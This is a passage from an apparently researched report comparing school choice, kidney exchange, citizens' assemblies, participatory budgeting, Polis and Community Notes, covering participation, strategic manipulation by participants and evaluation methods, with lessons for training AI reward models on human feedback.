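Freedman's kidney study is the clearest link between these markets and AI alignment. Rachel Freedman and Vincent Conitzer co-wrote both it and the 2024 position paper on social choice and alignment. In the position paper, however, Conitzer and colleagues cite the kidney study only as an example of recruiting evaluators online. They cite another study of kidney allocation as evidence that people can become indecisive when their answers have moral consequences. They do not discuss school choice, and their argument does not depend on these markets.

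School places and kidneys differ from a model's behaviour because each one goes to a single person. Ana can have Hill while Ben has Park, so their different tastes make the problem easier. If all three pupils had to attend the same school, their different tastes would cause conflict, as they do when one model serves everyone. Top trading cycles would not help, because the pupils would have no individual places to trade.

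Strategyproofness depends on this difference too. The proof for deferred acceptance assumes that each pupil cares only about their own place. When a group shares one result and has at least three options, every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards people for misreporting their preferences, as Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge. A developer who wants to derive a single set of behaviours from people who disagree therefore cannot have strategyproofness, the best-known achievement of school choice. School priorities also have no obvious counterpart in AI alignment. Boston could decide that a child with a sister at a school had a stronger claim to a place, but nobody has a comparable claim to a chatbot's answers.

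Developers could make models more like school places by offering different versions to different people. Unlike school places, though, versions are not scarce, so each user could choose one without a matching algorithm. Conitzer and colleagues discuss separate systems for separate groups, but note that a national government, for example, may need a single system for all its citizens.

Kidney exchange involves two tasks: setting weights and searching for the best set of cycles and chains under those weights. Only the first resembles model training. Freedman and colleagues fitted scores to people's comparisons, much as developers do when they train a reward model, but no exchange has adopted those scores. Hospitals rely on the search, which takes the weights as given and does not address how to combine conflicting opinions.

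Boston's old school assignment system looked successful because most families received their stated first choice, but many had considered their chances of admission when ranking schools. A reward model trained on ratings that people had exaggerated to influence the result would similarly misrepresent their preferences, and high accuracy in predicting those ratings would not reveal the problem.

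## Who takes part and who stays away

Families who want a state school place have to submit a list of schools, so school choice reaches nearly everyone it affects. The other systems rely on volunteers, usually only a few per cent of those who could take part. Comparing the systems requires knowing how many people were eligible, how many responded, and how many gave input that counted.

| System | Could take part | Responded | Input counted |
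|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Assembly UK, 2020 | About 60,000 people who received an invitation | 1,748 (2.9%) | 108 members (0.18%) |
| Aarau's budget vote, 2023 | About 22,000 residents | 1,330 residents (6%) | The same 1,330, plus some 370 outsiders |
| Świecie's budget vote, 2023 | 32,800 residents | 2,553 voters (7.8%) | The same 2,553 |
| vTaiwan's Uber consultation, 2015 | Taiwan's 23 million people | 1,737 voters (under 0.01%) | 1,238 after removals |

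### Response rates and turnout

Climate Assembly UK, which advised Parliament on how to reach net zero emissions, kept unusually full records. Parliament wrote to 30,000 households, four-fifths of them chosen at random from the whole country and the rest from the most deprived areas, where fewer people tend to reply. *The path to net zero*, the assembly's report, gives 1,748 positive replies, or 5.8 per cent of the letters, which is within the usual British range of 3 to 7 per cent.

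That rate overstates the public's interest, because each letter invited everyone aged 16 or over at the address. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, estimate that the letters reached about 60,000 eligible people, which halves the rate to 2.9 per cent. Response rates for different assemblies are therefore comparable only if the organisers all count letters or all count people invited.

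Of the 110 people selected, 108 came to the first weekend, and 103 took part in the sixth and last, which was held online because of the pandemic. Members received £150 a weekend, and the organisers paid for travel, meals and, where needed, childcare.

*Aarau Stadtidee 2023* gives 1,800 voters, but the city's final report, by Odermatt, Good and Najdl (2025), in *Stadtidee*, gives about 1,700, of whom only 1,330 lived in Aarau. Anyone with a valid Swiss social insurance number could vote. The 1,330 residents who voted were 9 per cent of the 14,310 people that researchers counted as eligible, or 6 per cent of all residents. The city had hoped for 5,000 voters and had twice sent flyers to every household.

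Hänggli Fricker and Pournaras write in *Engagement in a Participatory Budgeting Process with a Non-Majoritarian Voting Method* that low turnout is a common problem in participatory budgeting. A budget vote still counts every ballot submitted, whereas an assembly turns away most of its volunteers. But the assembly's members spend six weekends on the question. Aarau's voters rated how well informed they felt at 5.87 out of 10 on average.

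The numbers for vTaiwan depend on what counts as taking part. Plurality, a book Audrey Tang co-wrote, gives a peak of about 200,000 users, or 1 per cent of the population, but doesn't define a user. That figure could include people who opened an account or visited the site without ever voting. The number of people who voted in the Uber consultation is less than 1 per cent of that figure.

### Four minutes in Polis

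In Gelauff's 119 Polis conversations, the median number of participants was 332. A few conversations were much larger, and in 2018 the German left-wing movement Aufstehen attracted about 33,500 people to Polis. The median first session lasted 239 seconds and produced 28 votes. Only 8.5 per cent of participants came back for a second session.

A quarter of participants cast six votes or fewer in their first session. Polis normally needs seven votes before it places someone in an opinion group, so many of these people count in the totals for individual statements but do not influence the groups. Only 15.8 per cent of participants wrote a statement, so a small minority chose what the rest would vote on.

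Polis identifies people by a cookie, a small file stored in their browser. Someone who clears their cookies or switches from a phone to a laptop counts as a new participant, so the true number of people may be lower than the count, and the share who return may be higher.

Participants vote on a much larger share of the statements when the list is short. In 48 conversations with lists short enough for many people to finish, the median participant voted on 93 per cent of the statements. In 64 open-ended conversations, the median was 15 per cent. People spent about the same time in both kinds of conversation, but cast slightly more votes when the list was short, a median of 33 compared with 27. Gelauff suggests that people may like to finish a list when they can see the end, but conveners chose the length of their own lists, so other differences between the conversations could explain the gap.

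Experience from Estonia supports this. Yang and colleagues report that Tartu found fewer choices could raise participation in its budget vote, and that the city eventually limited the ballot to 25 projects. The drawback of a short list is that someone has to decide what to leave off.

### Who volunteers

Flanigan and colleagues (2020) studied who volunteered for Climate Assembly UK by comparing volunteers with respondents to the European Social Survey, which covers a cross-section of the population. Education had the strongest effect, with highly educated people more likely to volunteer. Older people, city dwellers, men and people from ethnic minorities were also more likely to volunteer. The result for ethnic minorities shows that organisers cannot assume which groups will stay away.

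Interest in the topic strongly affected who volunteered. In a 2019 poll, 5 per cent of people in the UK were "not at all concerned" about climate change, but only four of the roughly 1,700 volunteers (0.2 per cent) gave that answer. A proportional panel of 110 would have needed more such members than the whole pool contained.

The organisers made up for the shortage with people who held a milder view. Three of the final 108 members were not at all concerned, about half that group's proportional share, while sixteen were "not very concerned", or 14.8 per cent compared with 9 per cent in the poll. Together, the two groups were slightly over-represented. The assembly matched the population closely on age, region and education, where the organisers had plenty of volunteers. For example, 29.6 per cent of members had a higher education qualification, compared with 27.2 per cent of the population.

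The other systems are less well documented, but participation in them also seems uneven. In Aarau, 91 per cent of voters were Swiss nationals, and Odermatt and colleagues conclude that foreigners took part at a lower rate. The city had aimed its publicity at young people without the right to vote, through youth workers and a workshop with a school class, but the average voter was 43. Nearly all the WeBuildAI participants who gave their education had a degree. Gelauff's data include no ages or qualifications, so no one can tell from the votes whether the typical Polis conversation is just as skewed.

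### Quotas and reweighted lotteries

Quotas correct a skewed pool of volunteers only if organisers know which traits matter and what share of the population has each one. The volunteers from each group must also hold roughly the same views as the members who stayed away.

The method in the 2020 paper starts from each volunteer's chance of volunteering, qᵢ, and gives a larger chance of selection to those who were less likely to come forward. For a panel of k people, volunteer i's chance of selection is

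πᵢ = k · (1/qᵢ) / Σⱼ (1/qⱼ), summed over all volunteers j.

If everyone is equally likely to receive an invitation letter, differences in people's chances of volunteering and of being selected cancel out, as they did in the town that reserved five seats each for graduates and non-graduates.

Nobody can observe qᵢ directly, and organisers collect information only about people who reply. Flanigan and colleagues therefore combined the list of volunteers with the general survey. If a group makes up 20 per cent of the population and 40 per cent of the volunteers, its members must volunteer at twice the average rate. To handle several traits at once, the model multiplies a baseline chance by one factor per trait:

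qᵢ = β₀ · β(education) · β(age) · β(region) · …

The estimated baseline chance of volunteering was 8.8 per cent, and each factor can only lower it. If having few qualifications multiplied the chance by 0.4 and living in the countryside by 0.7, someone with both traits would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of volunteering. Among the actual volunteers, the lowest estimated chance was 0.78 per cent.

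On the real pool, the method of Flanigan and colleagues gave every group an expected number of seats within one seat of its proportional share. In a simulation of the whole process on an artificial population of 60 million, it gave everyone nearly the same chance of a seat. Under the older heuristic that the Sortition Foundation used at the time, some people had less than half of an equal chance and others had 1.3 times an equal chance. It was especially unfair to people with several traits that make volunteering unlikely, because separate quotas for women and for young people, for example, do not guarantee seats for young women.

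These results leave out concern about climate change. When Flanigan and colleagues included it, 754 of 1,000 simulated pools had fewer than six unconcerned volunteers, and the method could almost never produce a panel. It worked again only when they simulated far more invitations (600,000).

The simulation also took the estimated chances of volunteering as the truth, so it tested the lottery but not the estimates. The estimates depend on several assumptions:

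- The survey describes the population accurately.
- Each trait affects volunteering independently of the others.
- Nothing outside the recorded traits affects both volunteering and opinions.

Flanigan and colleagues checked that the model reproduced how often each trait, and each pair of traits, appeared among the volunteers. The check supports the second assumption but cannot test the third, because it uses only the recorded traits. LEXIMIN does not estimate anyone's chance of volunteering.

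### A trait nobody recorded

The town in the earlier example invites 1,000 graduates and 1,000 non-graduates to fill ten seats, with five reserved for each group. Suppose half of each group distrusts the council and is a third as likely to volunteer as the rest.

| Group | Invited | Volunteered | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates who trust the council | 500 | 60 | 6.25% |
| Graduates who distrust it | 500 | 20 | 6.25% |
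| Non-graduates who trust it | 500 | 15 | 25% |
| Non-graduates who distrust it | 500 | 5 | 25% |

The quotas produce the chances in the last column. They give the panel the right number of non-graduates, but on average 2.5 of its members distrust the council (20 × 0.0625 + 5 × 0.25), although half the town does.

Reweighting gives volunteers exactly the same chances of selection as the quotas, because the organisers know only the overall rates at which graduates and non-graduates volunteered. Sending more letters would not help either, since the larger pool would have the same proportions.

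If the organisers had asked about trust and knew how common distrust was in the town, either method could correct the panel. With reweighting, the 20 distrustful graduates would each have a 12.5 per cent chance and the five distrustful non-graduates a 50 per cent chance, so the panel would have five distrustful members on average. But the five non-graduates would stand in for 500 people, 495 of whom did not reply. If those five are unusual in some further way, the panel will be unusual in that way too.

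### The people who rate a model's answers

Developers who hire annotators have a different selection problem from organisers who look for volunteers. Paid annotators need no special interest in the topic, and a developer can keep recruiting until every group is large enough. The 1,002 Americans in Huang and colleagues' study were a paid sample of this kind.

Commercial training has sometimes relied on far fewer people. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to supply feedback for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Of the 19 who answered a survey about themselves, 17 had a degree and 14 were under 35. Among the respondents, Filipinos and Bangladeshis each outnumbered Americans. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that the contractors did not represent everyone the model would affect.

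The company also screened applicants partly on how often they agreed with the researchers' own judgements. This probably made the ratings more consistent, but it could also exclude people with unusual opinions. Climate Assembly UK, by contrast, reserved seats for people who doubted that climate change mattered. Most of the company's comparisons had only one annotator, so there was no second rating to balance an unusual one.

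The mix of annotators matters more when the groups disagree more. Suppose 80 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one. With equal numbers from each group, 55 per cent of the comparisons favour the blunt answer. If only a quarter of the annotators come from group A, the figure falls to 42.5 per cent, and a standard reward model scores the gentle answer higher. If 70 per cent of group B preferred the blunt answer, the same change in the mix would lower the total only from 75 to 72.5 per cent, and the blunt answer would still score higher. A developer therefore needs to know which questions the groups disagree on, as well as how many annotators come from each group.

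Reweighting is easier with annotators than with an assembly, whose seats cannot be divided. A developer can count one annotator's comparisons twice as heavily as another's when fitting the reward model. But the weights can correct only for traits the developer has recorded, and a rare group's views may depend on a few people whose mistakes are also weighted heavily.

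## Strategic behaviour and manipulation

Quotas and weights work only if people report their traits truthfully, and every aggregation rule relies on votes meaning what they appear to mean. People can distort a collective decision by misreporting their preferences, as Boston's parents did when they ranked schools tactically, or by misreporting who they are, for instance by claiming a trait that organisers are short of. They can also take part more than once under different names. Theorists call a rule false-name-proof if nobody can gain by doing that.

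Almost every system described so far is vulnerable to at least one of these tactics in theory. There is much less evidence that people use them, and most published figures come from proofs and simulations.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that no reasonable voting rule is strategyproof when at least three options can win. Their result applies to rules that pick one winner from people's rankings without using chance. Under any such rule, either one voter is a dictator whose favourite always wins, or some voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

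The 23-voter example at the start of this report shows how this happens. Under the Borda rule, C won with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A. Nine of the voters rank B first, C second and A last. If two of them falsely rank C last, C falls to 23 points, A rises to 22, and B wins. But if five or more of the nine do this, A overtakes B and wins, which is the result all nine like least.

To manipulate a vote safely, a voter needs to know how others will vote, including how many allies plan the same manipulation. Conitzer and colleagues accept that voters may be less tempted to manipulate when they don't know each other's preferences or which rule will count the votes. They add that designers often cannot ensure that voters lack this information, just as secrecy cannot guarantee that a computer system is secure.

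The theorem assumes that voters may rank the options in any order. A strategyproof rule does exist when the options lie on a scale and each person wants a result close to their own rating. In an example from the same paper, three evaluators rate a chatbot's answer from 0 to 10, and their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6, which average 5. If the first evaluator reports 0 instead of 3, the average drops to 4, closer to the 3 that evaluator wants. The median, or middle rating, is 6 in both cases, so the false rating doesn't help.

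But the median does not protect against false names. If the same evaluator opens two more accounts and rates the answer 0 from each, the five ratings are 0, 0, 3, 6 and 6. The median is now 3, the result the evaluator wanted.

### Tactics in budget votes

Under the Method of Equal Shares, voters can benefit from hiding their support for a project that will win anyway. Suppose ten voters share a budget of 100, so each controls 10.

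| Project | Cost | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Library | 50 | Voters 1 to 10 |
| Playground | 35 | Voters 1 to 7 |
| Bus shelter | 18 | Voters 8 to 10 |

If everyone votes honestly, each voter pays 5 for the library. Voters 1 to 7 then have 35 left between them, which pays for the playground. Voters 8 to 10 have only 15 left, so the bus shelter loses.

Suppose voter 8 leaves the library off the ballot. The other nine still fund it, at about 5.56 each. Voters 1 to 7 then have about 31 left, which is too little for the playground. Voters 8 to 10 have almost 19 and can pay for the shelter. After that, the city has 32 left, which is not enough to add the playground. Voter 8 gets both the library and the shelter by letting others pay for the library.

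Voter 8 would need to know the other ballots almost exactly to plan this. A cruder tactic is to vote only for one's favourite project and hope that others pay for the popular ones. About half of Wieliczka's voters supported a single project, but they were not necessarily free-riding, since people also vote that way when a neighbour asks them to back one playground. Świecie requires voters to choose at least three projects, which makes the tactic harder, though a voter can still add two projects that have no chance of winning.

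Organised campaigning can work without dishonesty. The well-coordinated citizens whom Baumeister and colleagues mention could have captured their city's budget with sincere votes. A proportional rule limits this, because a tenth of the voters control about a tenth of the money.

The same feature gives each extra ballot a definite value, which matters if someone buys votes or casts them in other people's names. In Wieliczka, where each voter's share ended at 313 zł, a hundred such ballots would have given a project up to about 31,000 zł in virtual money. The "green lessons" project fell 2 zł short, so one more supporter with money left could have won it 50,000 zł, though nobody could have known that before the count. Aarau asked voters for a valid Swiss social insurance number, which makes voting twice much harder but doesn't stop people selling their votes. Reruns of old ballots can't show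 how common these abuses are, because they treat every ballot as legitimate.

### False traits in assembly lotteries

*Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example based on a real pool of volunteers. Organisers want ten people for an assembly on climate policy and reserve two seats for people less concerned about the climate, because they make up 20 per cent of the population. Of 100 volunteers, only four are less concerned. A volunteer who truthfully reports being more concerned has a chance of selection of 8 in 96, or about 8 per cent. Claiming to be less concerned raises this to 2 in 5, or 40 per cent.

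When a volunteer wins a place by pretending to be less concerned about the climate, the group that really is less concerned loses a seat. The lie is easy to plan, since anyone could guess that less concerned people volunteer less often, and organisers can't check an opinion. No selection algorithm can remove the incentive to lie entirely, because quotas on a skewed pool always produce unequal chances of selection.

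The choice of algorithm affects how much a volunteer can gain by lying. Under LEXIMIN, a single lie can turn no chance of a seat into a certain one. Suppose a panel of ten must have exactly five graduates and exactly five city dwellers, and the volunteers are 10 urban graduates, 10 rural non-graduates and 80 rural graduates. A panel that includes a rural graduate can meet both quotas only if it also includes an urban non-graduate. None has volunteered, so the 80 rural graduates have no chance. If one of them claims to be an urban non-graduate, the other 79 can be selected, but only alongside that person. LEXIMIN makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible, so it always gives that person a seat.

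One of the 80 rural graduates now claims to be an urban non-graduate. Each panel that includes the liar has room for one of the other 79 rural graduates. LEXIMIN puts the liar on every panel because this raises those 79 people's chances. The table gives the liar's chance of selection under four algorithms, for this pool and for larger pools in the same proportions.

| Algorithm | 100 volunteers | 1,000 volunteers | 10,000 volunteers |
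|---|---|---|---|
| LEXIMIN | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MaxEntropy | 98% | 68% | 17% |
| Goldilocks | 89% | 28% | 9% |
| Minimax | 45% | 5% | 0.5% |

This pool is extreme, but tests on eight real pools gave similar results. Flanigan and colleagues let one volunteer lie by claiming the most under-represented value of every trait, which takes only census figures and a rough idea of who tends to volunteer. Under LEXIMIN, the possible gain from lying stayed high even when the researchers enlarged the pools by copying them several times. It fell quickly under two rules that penalise high chances of selection, one of them nearly the same as Minimax. But in every pool, both of those rules left at least one honest volunteer with no chance of selection. The tests used a simplified lottery that meets the quotas only on average.

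Goldilocks is meant to avoid both faults. Baharav and Flanigan prove that if c volunteers in a pool of n lie together, none of them can raise their chance of selection by more than an amount proportional to √c/n. Under LEXIMIN, the gain can be proportional to c/n. If liars make up a fixed share of the pool, say a tenth, a larger pool therefore gives no protection under LEXIMIN, while under Goldilocks the limit halves each time the pool quadruples.

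The proof requires more volunteers with each combination of traits than the panel has seats, which real pools with many quotas seldom provide. It also requires that every honest volunteer could be on some valid panel, and the pool in the table fails this condition. Baharav and Flanigan tested nine real pools. In the one where the two algorithms differed most, LEXIMIN made the highest chance of selection 3.5 times the lowest value achievable, and Goldilocks made it 1.38 times that value.

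Under assumptions similar to those of Flanigan and colleagues, De Azevedo and Gölz prove that no algorithm makes the possible gain from manipulation shrink faster than MaxEntropy does as the pool grows. This guarantee covers only the rate of decline, so the gain can still be large at the size of a real pool, as the table shows. The largest pool in the 2021 comparison had 1,727 people. De Azevedo and Gölz also mention that when the draw is highly random, nobody can tell in advance whom to bribe. Under LEXIMIN, a volunteer who is almost certain of a seat would be worth bribing before the draw.

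Misreporting happens in practice. Baharav and Flanigan report anecdotes from organisers that people who misreport usually claim to belong to more marginalised groups, especially where the claim is hard to check or challenge. They seem to act alone, either to get a seat or to take one from another group. The anecdotes include no numbers, so the share of panel members who lied about themselves is unknown. Organisers can reduce the temptation by dropping quotas on traits that strongly affect volunteering, but those are often the quotas an assembly most needs. A better remedy is to recruit a larger pool and use an algorithm other than LEXIMIN, though this means sending more letters.

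### Extra accounts in Polis

Polis has weak protection against people who take part more than once. A convener may ask participants to log in, but otherwise anyone who clears their cookies can vote again.

Gelauff removed two of his 271 conversations, less than 1 per cent, because of "vote-integrity concerns". This is a minimum estimate of manipulation, because a person who votes carefully from several browsers leaves much the same record as several people, and conveners may be less willing to publish a conversation that went wrong.

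Under Polis's consensus score, fake accounts help an attacker much more in some groups than in others. Suppose Polis has sorted 1,000 participants into groups of 700 and 300, and a statement has 90 per cent support in the large group and 10 per cent in the small one, giving it a score of about 0.09. Adding 200 false supporters to the large group hardly changes the score. If the 200 accounts instead vote like the small group on everything else and then agree with this statement, support in the small group rises to 46 per cent and the score to 0.41. The attacker has to imitate opponents, which takes fewer accounts when the opposing group is smaller.

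The work is modest. At seven votes each, the minimum for a place in a group, 200 accounts need 1,400 votes. One person could cast these in a little over three hours at the pace of the median first session. In practice it would take more effort, because the attacker has to clear cookies and can't choose which statement comes next. An automated script would reduce the effort.

### Community Notes

Community Notes also rewards agreement between opposing camps, but on a far larger scale. On X, and now at Meta, contributors write notes that add context to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. The system publishes a note only if people who tend to disagree about other notes agree that it is helpful. To measure this, it uses matrix factorisation, a technique that estimates the positions of raters and notes relative to one another from past ratings. A rater's support counts for little if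 their usual leaning would predict it.

This blocks the simplest attack, because a thousand false accounts with the same opinions look like one camp. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) describes a way around this defence, much like the attack on Polis. The accounts first rate ordinary notes so that the system places them in different camps. They then all rate the target note as helpful, and the system counts this as agreement across a divide that the attackers created.

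*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulates attempts to keep notes from appearing. Coordinated raters marked good notes as unhelpful only when the notes had a particular slant. When about 20 per cent of all raters did this, the system published none of the targeted notes, and other notes were unaffected. A smaller share of raters could break the system by sabotaging notes at random. Coordinated raters are easier to detect because fewer notes with the targeted slant are published, but an operator would still have to rule out other causes, such as fewer people writing such notes.

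Both results come from studying the algorithm, not from observing a group manipulate it. They also concern its core, and X and Meta have added components to counter abuse and organised brigades of raters. Those defences suggest that the companies take the threat seriously, but they don't show how often anyone has attempted manipulation. A fifth of all raters would be a very large conspiracy on a platform of this size, though a fifth could be far fewer people if few rate notes on a given subject.

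### Why researchers have found so little

Boston's school assignment system is the main exception to the shortage of evidence. A child's school matters a great deal to a family, the old rule was simple enough for parents to learn the tactics, and economists had thousands of complete lists to examine. Hospitals that keep their easiest-to-match pairs out of a kidney exchange also have a lot to gain and understand the system well.

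Most of the other systems offer less to gain from manipulation. Taiwan's government had no duty to act on a vTaiwan consultation, so stuffing one with false accounts would have achieved little. Low stakes probably explain much of the apparent honesty, and if so, that honesty may not last. Flanigan and colleagues expect the incentive to lie to grow as assemblies handle more important decisions, and Baharav and Flanigan think that organised groups might then replace individuals as the manipulators.

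Complicated rules may also protect a system from manipulation for a while. Few residents of Wieliczka could have worked out how to free-ride under Equal Shares. But a campaign needs only one person who understands the rule and can tell supporters how to exploit it, as Boston's parents' group did.

Neither explanation can be tested properly because cheating is so hard to detect. A false opinion on a volunteer's form, a tactical ballot and a second Polis account all look like honest input. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that participants are honest, especially for Polis and for opinion quotas in lotteries.

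### Raters who distort feedback to a model

Conitzer and colleagues warn that the standard reward model is vulnerable to evaluators who misreport strategically. Annotators who only choose between two answers have no scale on which to exaggerate, but they can still manipulate the scores because the reward model combines comparisons of many answers. Suppose that the 23 voters are annotators who each compare every pair of three answers. In the idealised case where the scores follow the Borda rule, two annotators who falsely report preferring A to C would move B above C.

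Taking the median would help prevent manipulation of ratings on a scale, but it needs several ratings of the same answer. OpenAI collected only one annotator's judgement for most of the comparisons it used to train InstructGPT. The median's guarantee against manipulation also assumes that evaluators care only about the rating of the answer in front of them, whereas someone trying to influence a model cares about how it will answer other prompts.

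Correcting for an unrepresentative group of annotators creates the same incentive to misreport traits as quotas in a lottery do. If a developer gives more weight to people from an underrepresented group, anyone who falsely claims to belong to it gains influence. Flanigan and colleagues note that their lottery problem resembles a known one in machine learning, in which people misreport their traits to get a favourable decision from a trained classifier. A company that hires and vets its annotators can check some traits and prevent duplicate accounts. Both are much harder with feedback from anonymous members of the public.

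Community Notes is the closest large deployment to reward model training, since it also fits a model to many people's ratings. In the 2025 simulations, coordinated raters suppressed one kind of note without affecting the rest. If a group similarly distorted a reward model's training data on one subject, a developer who checked only the model's average accuracy could easily miss the distortion.

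## How success has been measured

If evaluators can't tell honest votes from tactical ones, they can't directly check whether a system gave people what they wanted. Researchers have instead relied on five kinds of evidence, each suited to a different question.

Rerunning past inputs under a different rule isolates the rule's effect only if people would have given the same inputs under that rule. This assumption is fairly safe for assembly lotteries but false for the school preference lists that families submitted under Boston's old system.

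Surveys and laboratory studies measure whether people think a procedure is fair. The answers depend heavily on what the researchers show them.

Counts of government action, such as vTaiwan's figure of 80 per cent, are meant to measure influence.

Randomised trials measure effects on participants. Esterling, Neblo and Jewell (2025) recruited several hundred constituents of two sitting US senators and randomly assigned them to discuss immigration reform online, think it through alone, or only read information about it. Discussion brought more benefits on several measures. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) describes a deliberation experiment that followed participants for a year to see whether deliberating affected them as voters. Both experiments tested discussion, not ways of choosing members or counting votes.

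Before-and-after studies measure outcomes such as where pupils enrol, and assume that nothing else important changed in the meantime.

| System | Rerun or simulation | Perceived fairness or representation | Influence on decisions | Randomised trial | Outcomes before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly lotteries | Ten pools, later 47 | Experiments on who feels represented | Studies of single assemblies | Of discussion, not of selection | None found |
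| Polis | Votes rescored by other formulas | Workshop ratings, interviews in Austria | Disputed 80 per cent figure | One, of summaries | None found |
| Equal Shares | Polish and Dutch ballots | Laboratory study in Zurich | Result was binding | Of explanations, in the laboratory | None found |
| WeBuildAI | 1,760 donations | Interviews with participants | Apparently never in use | None found | None found |
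| School choice | Boston and New Orleans lists | None found | Result was binding | None found | New York, two consecutive years |
| Kidney exchange | Simulated exchanges | Survey on who should have priority | Matching in use, survey weights not | None found | None found |

Only school choice has an entry in the last column. School districts record where every pupil applied and enrolled, so economists could compare the two years without collecting new data. Nobody keeps similar records of how a budget vote or an assembly affected a town.

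### The Zurich experiment on ballots and rules

The laboratory study by Yang and colleagues provides the most detailed evidence on how voters judge a proportional rule. In March 2023, 180 students at Zurich's two main universities voted on how to spend an imaginary participatory budget of 60,000 Swiss francs. Only 16 had already heard of participatory budgeting. They chose among 24 projects, mostly adapted from real proposals in the city, which cost either 5,000 or 10,000 francs each. To encourage serious answers, the researchers paid each student up to 20 francs extra, depending on how much of the budget went to projects the student had chosen.

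Every student voted six times on the same list, each time with a different ballot:

- choose any number of projects
- choose exactly five
- spread 5 points over the projects
- spread 10 points over the projects
- choose five and rank them
- spread 10 points over those same five

The students then ranked the ballots by how strongly they would recommend them to a city. The last two ranked highest, almost tied. The simplest ballot, which let students choose any number of projects, was the one they rated easiest, but it ranked last, mostly because it gave them no way to show which projects mattered more. How well a ballot captured a student's preferences strongly predicted how strongly they recommended it, while ease of use had no detectable effect.

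An earlier online study by Fairstein, Benadè and Gal, which Yang and colleagues discuss, points the other way. Its more than 1,800 participants gave the highest ratings for both ease and expressiveness to a ballot on which they chose up to five projects. Each had used only one ballot, whereas the Zurich students could compare six. People may not notice the lack of a ranking ballot until they have tried one, and residents in a real vote use only the ballot their city has picked.

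Most of the ballot formats led to similar winners, and the counting rule mattered more than the format. Switching formats changed the outcome for an average of 1.69 projects under the greedy rule and 1.13 under Equal Shares. This agrees with the Polish reruns.

In the second part, the students judged two sets of winning projects, labelled only A and B, which the researchers had produced by applying the greedy rule and Equal Shares to the votes of 200 simulated voters. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' average satisfaction was 2.83 with the greedy result and 3.44 with the Equal Shares result, and their average fairness ratings were 2.99 and 3.61. The paper also reports that 87 per cent considered Equal Shares fairer, but this figure probably includes students who rated the two equally fair. If 87 per cent had rated Equal Shares at least one point higher, the others would have had to rate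 it almost two points lower on average for the gap to be only 0.62.

The researchers then divided the students into three groups and gave each a different explanation. The table shows the average fairness ratings before and after, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Explanation | Equal Shares before | Equal Shares after | Greedy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| How each rule works | 0.54 | 1.03 | 0.11 before, 0.16 after |
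| How much each simulated voter got | 0.63 | 0.80 | From slightly negative to slightly positive |
| How the money was split among districts and topics | 0.64 | 0.97 | From near zero to −0.31 |

Among the students who read how the rules work, 49 per cent said they understood Equal Shares well, compared with 87 per cent for the greedy rule, yet they trusted Equal Shares more. Students also tended to call the greedy result fair when it funded projects they had chosen, but their fairness ratings of Equal Shares had no significant link to what they had won. This finding matters because losing voters need a reason other than personal gain to accept a result.

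The study has several limits. Students in one city are not a cross-section of voters, and everyone used the ballots in the same order. The trust question had different answer labels before and after the explanations, so changes in trust are hard to interpret. All three groups received an explanation, so part of the rise in ratings could come from being asked twice. The results table also highlighted each project's district and topic, and one of the two sets of simulated votes was deliberately polarised, which encouraged students to judge by proportionality. Dominik Peters, one of the six researchers, co-invented Equal Shares.

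Preliminary results shaped Aarau's vote a few months later. The city adopted Equal Shares and a 10-point ballot, close to the one the students had ranked third. Before the vote, the city's website explained the rule much as the study had, and afterwards it showed how the money was divided among districts. Equal Shares funded 17 projects, while the greedy rule would have funded seven. The researchers have not repeated the fairness questions with a comparison group of residents who lived under the result.

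### A randomised trial of Polis summaries

*The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations* (Venkat, 2024), a master's thesis at MIT, reports the only randomised trial of Polis. Policymakers can't read thousands of statements, so they rely on a short selection. The trial compared three ways of choosing it. The first was Polis's own method, based on its opinion groups. The second came from computational social choice and is designed to cover every perspective in the conversation. The third came from abstract argumentation theory, which studies which claims conflict, and is designed to select statements that don't contradict one another within each perspective.

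Participants from a nationally representative sample reported how well the summaries represented their concerns. According to the thesis's abstract, the social choice method "consistently outperforms" the Polis method. The abstract doesn't give the size of the difference or the number of participants. Venkat also writes that the social choice method needs more theoretical work before it fully suits real conversations.

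This trial is better evidence than a rerun in one respect, because people judged the selections themselves and were randomly assigned which ones they saw. Its result is consistent with the theoretical worry that Polis's summaries can leave a minority unrepresented. But feeling represented by a list of statements is only the first step towards influence, and the trial didn't test whether an official who read the better list would decide differently.

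Some researchers use language models instead of people to judge summaries. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations* reports that the models' judgments agree only weakly with human ones, so trials with human judges are hard to replace.

### Austria's climate assembly

Austria's national climate assembly, the Klimarat, is the best example of outsiders studying Polis in use. It began in January 2022 with 84 citizens, who met over six weekends. After the fourth weekend, its working groups put draft ideas to the public in five Polis conversations, on energy, housing, mobility, food and land use, and production and consumption.

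Paice and Rausch, who brought Polis into the process, report in *Creating an online conversation between a nation and a mini-public* that between 5,000 and 6,000 people cast 833,000 votes in 12 days, helped by a front-page story in the country's largest tabloid. They call the experience a "wonderful precedent", but add that in many ways it did not work out as they had expected.

Two universities evaluated the assembly. Aron Buzogány and colleagues at BOKU, a university in Vienna, wrote the *Evaluation Report of the Austrian Climate Citizens' Assembly* (2022), using documents, observation, interviews and media coverage. Praprotnik, Ingruber and colleagues at the university in Krems wrote a separate report. The climate ministry paid for part of the evaluation, but it told the Austrian Parliament in answer to a question (2022) that the universities chose the team and divided the work themselves.

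ecolecon.eu's *Climate assemblies* summarises the finding that the assembly met its organisers' expectations of informing citizens, giving them a safe place for serious discussion and helping them produce strong recommendations. The members interviewed also praised the idea of involving the public, but they judged the Polis exercise "exclusively critically", according to the evaluation quoted by Paice and Rausch.

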